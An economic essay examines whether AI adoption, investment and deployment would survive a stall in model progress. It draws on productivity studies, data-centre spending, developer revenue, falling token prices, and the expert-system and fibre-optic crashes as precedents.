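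The change from a loss to a probable gain suggests that better models removed part of the obstacle. If models had stopped improving in early 2025, some of these developers might never have gained much from AI on their own projects. But the returning developers had also had months to practise, and developers would keep practising if progress stalled. METR's estimates don't separate the effect of practice from the effect of better models.

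A July 2026 study by He and colleagues examined a firm that had told its staff to use AI. Pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for review, rose to 2.09 times their earlier level. A mandate doesn't change what a model can do, so if it caused much of the increase, the models had useful abilities that staff had not been using, as would be expected if there were an overhang. But the ratio alone doesn't separate the mandate's effect from that of better models. Staff under a mandate may also submit smaller or less important changes, since AI makes them so easy to produce.

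More pull requests also need more reviewing. Suppose a team used to submit 100 a week, each taking an hour to review, and now submits 209. If reviewers have only 150 hours a week, 59 pull requests are left waiting after the first week and 118 after the second. The firm can use only 50% more code than before, even though its programmers are producing more than twice as much.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found a gap of this kind. AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but releases, the finished versions that developers make available to users, rose by only 30%. A simple calculation shows how both could be true. If coding takes a share *s* of the work behind a release, becomes 2.8 times as fast, and everything else stays the same, then

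$$\frac{1}{(1 - s) + s/2.8} = 1.3$$

which gives *s* ≈ 0.36. Coding would be a little over a third of the work. Even if it took no time at all, releases could rise by only about 56%. The calculation is rough, because 180% is the largest effect they found and more activity is not the same as faster work. Counting releases also leaves out how much each one improves the product.

Some of the remaining two thirds is organisational. A firm can automate its tests, remove unnecessary approvals, and release software weekly instead of monthly. It could keep making such changes for years with the same models. Other parts depend on abilities that models may lack, such as judging whether a feature is worth building or whether a change will cause trouble in a system that few people understand.

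Code review shows why the two explanations are hard to distinguish. A new programmer learns a team's standards in a few months by having work sent back. A model that learned on the job could do the same, so Patel would blame existing models' failure on their inability to learn this way. But the team could also write its standards down and turn as many as possible into automatic tests, and then an existing model could check much of the code. If progress stalled, teams would have only this second option, and each would have to decide whether the time it saves on review is worth the months of writing.

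## Whether investment and deployment would survive a stall

Firms can spend years fitting existing models into their work only if someone keeps running those models at a price the firms can afford. In late 2026, companies were building data centres on the assumption that demand for AI would keep growing very fast. If progress stopped, some of that investment would probably stop too. But AI developers would save most of what they spend on training, and the data centres already built would remain.

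### What data centres cost and what AI developers earn

After the first quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that their guidance was $720–740 billion by October. If everything they buy lasts five years, the midpoint of $730 billion means $146 billion of depreciation a year.

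That sum is rough. It is inflated by treating buildings as if they last only five years and by including some spending on things like warehouses. But it also leaves out electricity, staff, other companies' data centres, and everything the four firms buy in other years. Phillips (2026) reports in *The AI boom has a new complication* that Goldman Sachs expects the largest American cloud companies to spend $1.1 trillion in 2027. On the same five-year assumption, that would add $220 billion a year.

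OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue is usually given as a run rate, which scales a recent period's revenue up to a full year. Anthropic's was $81 billion at the end of October, according to company filings cited in Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*. OpenAI's is less certain. In September, Axios put its annual recurring revenue near $70 billion, relying on unnamed sources. But Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had told investors to expect $35 billion for the whole of 2026. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because at $70 billion a year OpenAI would bring in half of that $35 billion in the last quarter alone.

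| | Billion dollars a year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation on the four firms' 2026 spending | About 146 | Company guidance and an assumed five-year life |
| Anthropic's run rate | 81 | Company filings |
| OpenAI's run rate | About 70 | Unnamed sources |

The two run rates add up to slightly more than the depreciation, but the developers don't spend all their revenue on data centres. Computing and infrastructure took 55% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI* (2026). If OpenAI spent the same share, the two would pay about $83 billion a year for computing, and some of that would go to suppliers other than the four firms. But the four firms also sell computing to many other customers and use AI in their own products. Business Standard's *AI capex boom*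 (2026) reports that Google's cloud revenue doubled in a year to $30.7 billion a quarter.

The four firms can no longer easily pay for their investment themselves. In the first nine months of 2026, they invested $496.7 billion of the $498 billion they took in from their operations, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). A year earlier, they had $144 billion left over. Alphabet now plans to raise $85 billion from investors and Meta $95 billion, so further building depends on what those investors expect.

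### How a stall could cut deployment

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a price that valued it at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares it may still have to issue (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). That valuation was more than 18 times its annual revenue run rate. If its revenue stopped growing at $81 billion a year, it kept a quarter of that as profit, and investors paid 20 times its annual profit, the company would be worth about $400 billion, nearly three quarters less than at the offering.

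Existing models can keep running after share prices fall, but raising money becomes more expensive, and some developers need to raise it soon. According to the Financial Times report, OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in one quarter and was struggling to close a $20 billion funding round. The round would cover four or five months of losses at that rate, or somewhat longer because part of the loss is staff pay in shares rather than cash.

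Long contracts are a second danger. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised another $107.3 billion in November, so it could survive a bad year. But spread over ten years, the commitments average about $90 billion a year, which is more than its October run rate.

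Anthropic can cancel some of these contracts early. It must pay for the rest whether or not it uses the computing power, while many of its customers can leave at any time, as Muppidi and Hirsch point out in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*. If revenue stopped growing, the company could end up in the position Amodei described to Patel, bankrupt even though its technology works.

AI developers and their customers may run short of money at the same time. Kharazian estimates from Ramp's data that 1% of businesses account for 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from business customers, and many of those businesses are start-ups that depend on venture capital. If investors lost faith in AI, these start-ups would have to cut their spending just when the developers most needed the revenue.

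If an AI developer went bankrupt, its model weights would still exist, and a buyer could keep selling access to a good model. The people who adapt models to particular jobs would be harder to replace. Many work for small companies that build harnesses and connect AI to customers' records. If those companies closed, a chain of dental clinics might still have access to the same model but have nobody to set it up.

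A market crash could also hurt firms outside AI. The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook Update* of January 2026 warned that investors might reassess their expectations of AI. It estimated that a moderate fall in AI share prices, together with tighter credit, would lower global growth by about 0.4 percentage points. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of December 2025 warned that AI companies' share prices looked especially stretched, and that lenders could also lose money as more AI infrastructure was built with debt. Neither institution predicted a crash, but if one led to a recession, many firms would put off the kind of reorganisation that makes AI more useful.

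Investors can also lose confidence without any stall. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta lost about $900 billion of market value after reporting their results in late October 2026, while the main measures of AI ability were still rising. Investors worried about the cost of data centres and the returns on them. A funding crisis could therefore cause a stall by cutting off money for training.

### What falling token prices mean for users and vendors

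Businesses that connect their software to a model usually pay by the token. Nolan reports that a million tokens cost Ramp's customers about $1.15 in March 2026 and $0.68 by early September. A separate index from Silicon Data fell by 54% between late May and October. The fall in prices is clearer than their exact level, since Ramp's *How much do AI tokens cost businesses?* gives an average of only $0.72 for April.

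An average like this can fall even if no vendor cuts its prices. Suppose a firm sends half its tokens to a model that costs $2 per million and half to one that costs $0.20. It pays $1.10 per million on average. If it cuts the expensive model's share to a fifth, the average falls to $0.56. Ramp's customers have been shifting towards cheaper models in this way.

Vendors have cut prices as well. In September, OpenAI halved its prices for software developers on two models, according to UA.News' *Spending on AI tokens rose only 1.5% in August–September*. Agents also lower the average price because they reread the same material many times, and vendors charge less for text they have already stored.

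For users, this is simply good news. Vendors have to sell many more tokens to earn the same amount. In October the average price on Ramp fell by 21% and spending rose by 1.65%, so the number of tokens must have grown by

$$\frac{1.0165}{0.79} - 1 \approx 29\%$$

Vendors supplied 29% more tokens for almost the same money, although cheaper models also cost them less to run.

Many investors had counted on the Jevons paradox, named after an economist who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would make Britain burn more coal. They expected cheaper tokens to lead people to buy so many more that total spending would rise. Until the summer, this seemed to be happening. Token spending on Ramp jumped by 42% in July, but rose by only 1.5% over August and September combined. Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, finds spending also flattening on OpenRouter, a service that gives software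 developers access to many models.

Anthropic's own figures show that its run rate grew by $10 billion, or 14%, in October, while Ramp's customers increased their token spending on Anthropic by just 0.5%. Most of the growth must have come from customers or products that Ramp's token data don't capture, so flat spending among Ramp's customers doesn't prove that demand has levelled off.

Agents that work day and night could still use the data centres' capacity. Thompson argues that they use so many tokens that the industry needs everything it is building. Ramp's economists looked for signs of these agents in weekly usage patterns and found that Sunday's share of business token use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026. That is about the same as Sunday's share of card payments, so most use apparently still starts with an employee at work.

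Ramp's co-chief executive, Eric Glyman, suggested in an interview reported in Freedom Bunker's *It’s Very Clear In The Data* (2026) that much of the work businesses buy AI for, perhaps including accounting, doesn't need a more capable model than they already have. If he is right, most customers would lose little in a stall. Developers would lose more, because they charge their highest prices for leading models.

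### How a stall could spread AI further

A stall would reduce spending on training, which is a large cost. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure to train and run its models in the first half of 2026, and made an operating loss of $693 million. If we assume for illustration that training took 40% of that spending, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $2.9 billion without it.

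The saving would take time, because Anthropic would have to wait for contracts to end or find someone to take over the capacity. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, could not use its Colossus 1 data centre and handed it to Anthropic, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). But demand was growing quickly then, whereas in a stall many companies would be trying to get rid of capacity at once.

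It also matters whether all developers stall together. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to have AI improve itself and a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. If no developer could improve its models, Anthropic could stop paying for larger ones without falling behind, but a developer that stalled alone would lose its customers.

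Owners of data centres no longer needed for training could sell inference very cheaply. Suppose a server costs $40,000, lasts five years, and uses $2,000 of electricity and maintenance a year. Its owner has to earn $10,000 a year from it to break even. Once the owner has bought it, though, running it is better than switching it off as long as it earns more than $2,000 a year. In a glut, the price of inference could therefore fall by as much as 80% before owners started shutting servers down. The owners or their lenders would bear the loss.

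Buyers would also have less reason to wait for lower prices. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a fixed level of AI performance falls about 13-fold a year (Tom's Hardware, *The price of AI is crashing*). If a task costs $130,000 a year to automate today and $10,000 next year, a firm that would save $100,000 a year by automating it should wait. The estimate is based on the cost of answering difficult science questions, so prices for other work may fall at a different rate.

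However, much of the fall in price comes from newer models that do the same work with less computation. If models stopped improving, those savings would end, and the firm in the example might wait many years for the price to reach $10,000. Firms that already profit from AI would gain from a stall, while those that need it to become much cheaper could lose.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would protect users from a vendor's failure. According to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, they accounted for 56% of the tokens passing through the software company Vercel's AI service in August 2026, up from 13% in April, but only 14% of the spending. A token on a closed model therefore cost, on average, nearly eight times as much as one on an open-weight model. Vercel's customers are software developers, who can switch models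 more easily than most firms.

If methods stopped improving but developers kept training new models, open-weight models might catch up with closed ones, which would push prices down further. If developers stopped training new models too, the gap in ability between open and closed models would remain. Either way, a firm that had downloaded a model could keep using it even if the developer went bankrupt.

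### Expert systems after the crash of 1987

AI has been through a crash like this before. In the 1980s, companies bought expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. One of the best known was XCON, which the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used to check that customers' orders contained the right parts. Estimates of its savings by 1986 range from $25 million to $40 million a year.

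Many developers wrote such programs on Lisp machines, expensive computers designed for the programming language Lisp. The market for these machines collapsed in 1987 because ordinary workstations had become fast enough to do the same work for much less money. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt that year, and its rival Symbolics followed in 1993. Digital kept using XCON, which saved it money regardless of what happened to those companies.

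XCON also shows that keeping an old system in use takes work. By 1987 it had about 6,200 rules, and roughly half of them changed every year as Digital brought out new products. A language model can read a new parts catalogue without retraining, so it should need less upkeep of this kind. But if nobody trained new models, the existing ones' built-in knowledge would become outdated, and they would increasingly depend on searching for recent information.

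The comparison with expert systems is reassuring about AI systems that already pay for themselves, but less informative about new ones. Sales of new expert systems suffered when the excitement faded, and many firms abandoned projects that were hard to maintain. Digital could also run XCON on its own computers, whereas a firm that rents a closed model over the internet depends on the provider to keep it running.

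### The fibre-optic glut after 2000

In the late 1990s, telephone and network companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable, expecting internet traffic to grow much faster than it did. By common estimates, they were using less than 5% of the fibre in the United States after the crash. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. A Singaporean company later bought more than 60% of Global Crossing for $250 million.

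Traffic kept growing throughout, roughly doubling each year by the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko's estimates. The crash ruined investors, but the cables remained, and buyers who had paid a small fraction of the original cost could sell capacity cheaply. Video streaming and other services later used that capacity. Rising use did not protect the companies that had built the network, because prices fell too fast. AI vendors face the same risk from falling token prices.

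Surplus AI chips hold their value less well than surplus fibre. Fibre from 2000 can still carry traffic today, and engineers have greatly increased its capacity by changing the equipment at each end. A chip may be worth running for only about five years, and it uses a lot of electricity. In a ten-year stall, a glut would keep inference cheap for perhaps the first half. After that, somebody would have to buy new servers at a price that covered their full cost.

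That cost might have fallen a great deal by then. If computation per dollar kept rising 40% a year, the rate Epoch AI has estimated, the computing power of the $40,000 server would cost about $7,400 after five years. Spreading that over another five years and adding the same $2,000 in annual running costs gives about $3,500 a year instead of $10,000. But chipmakers pay for such improvements out of sales, and they would sell far fewer chips in a stall.
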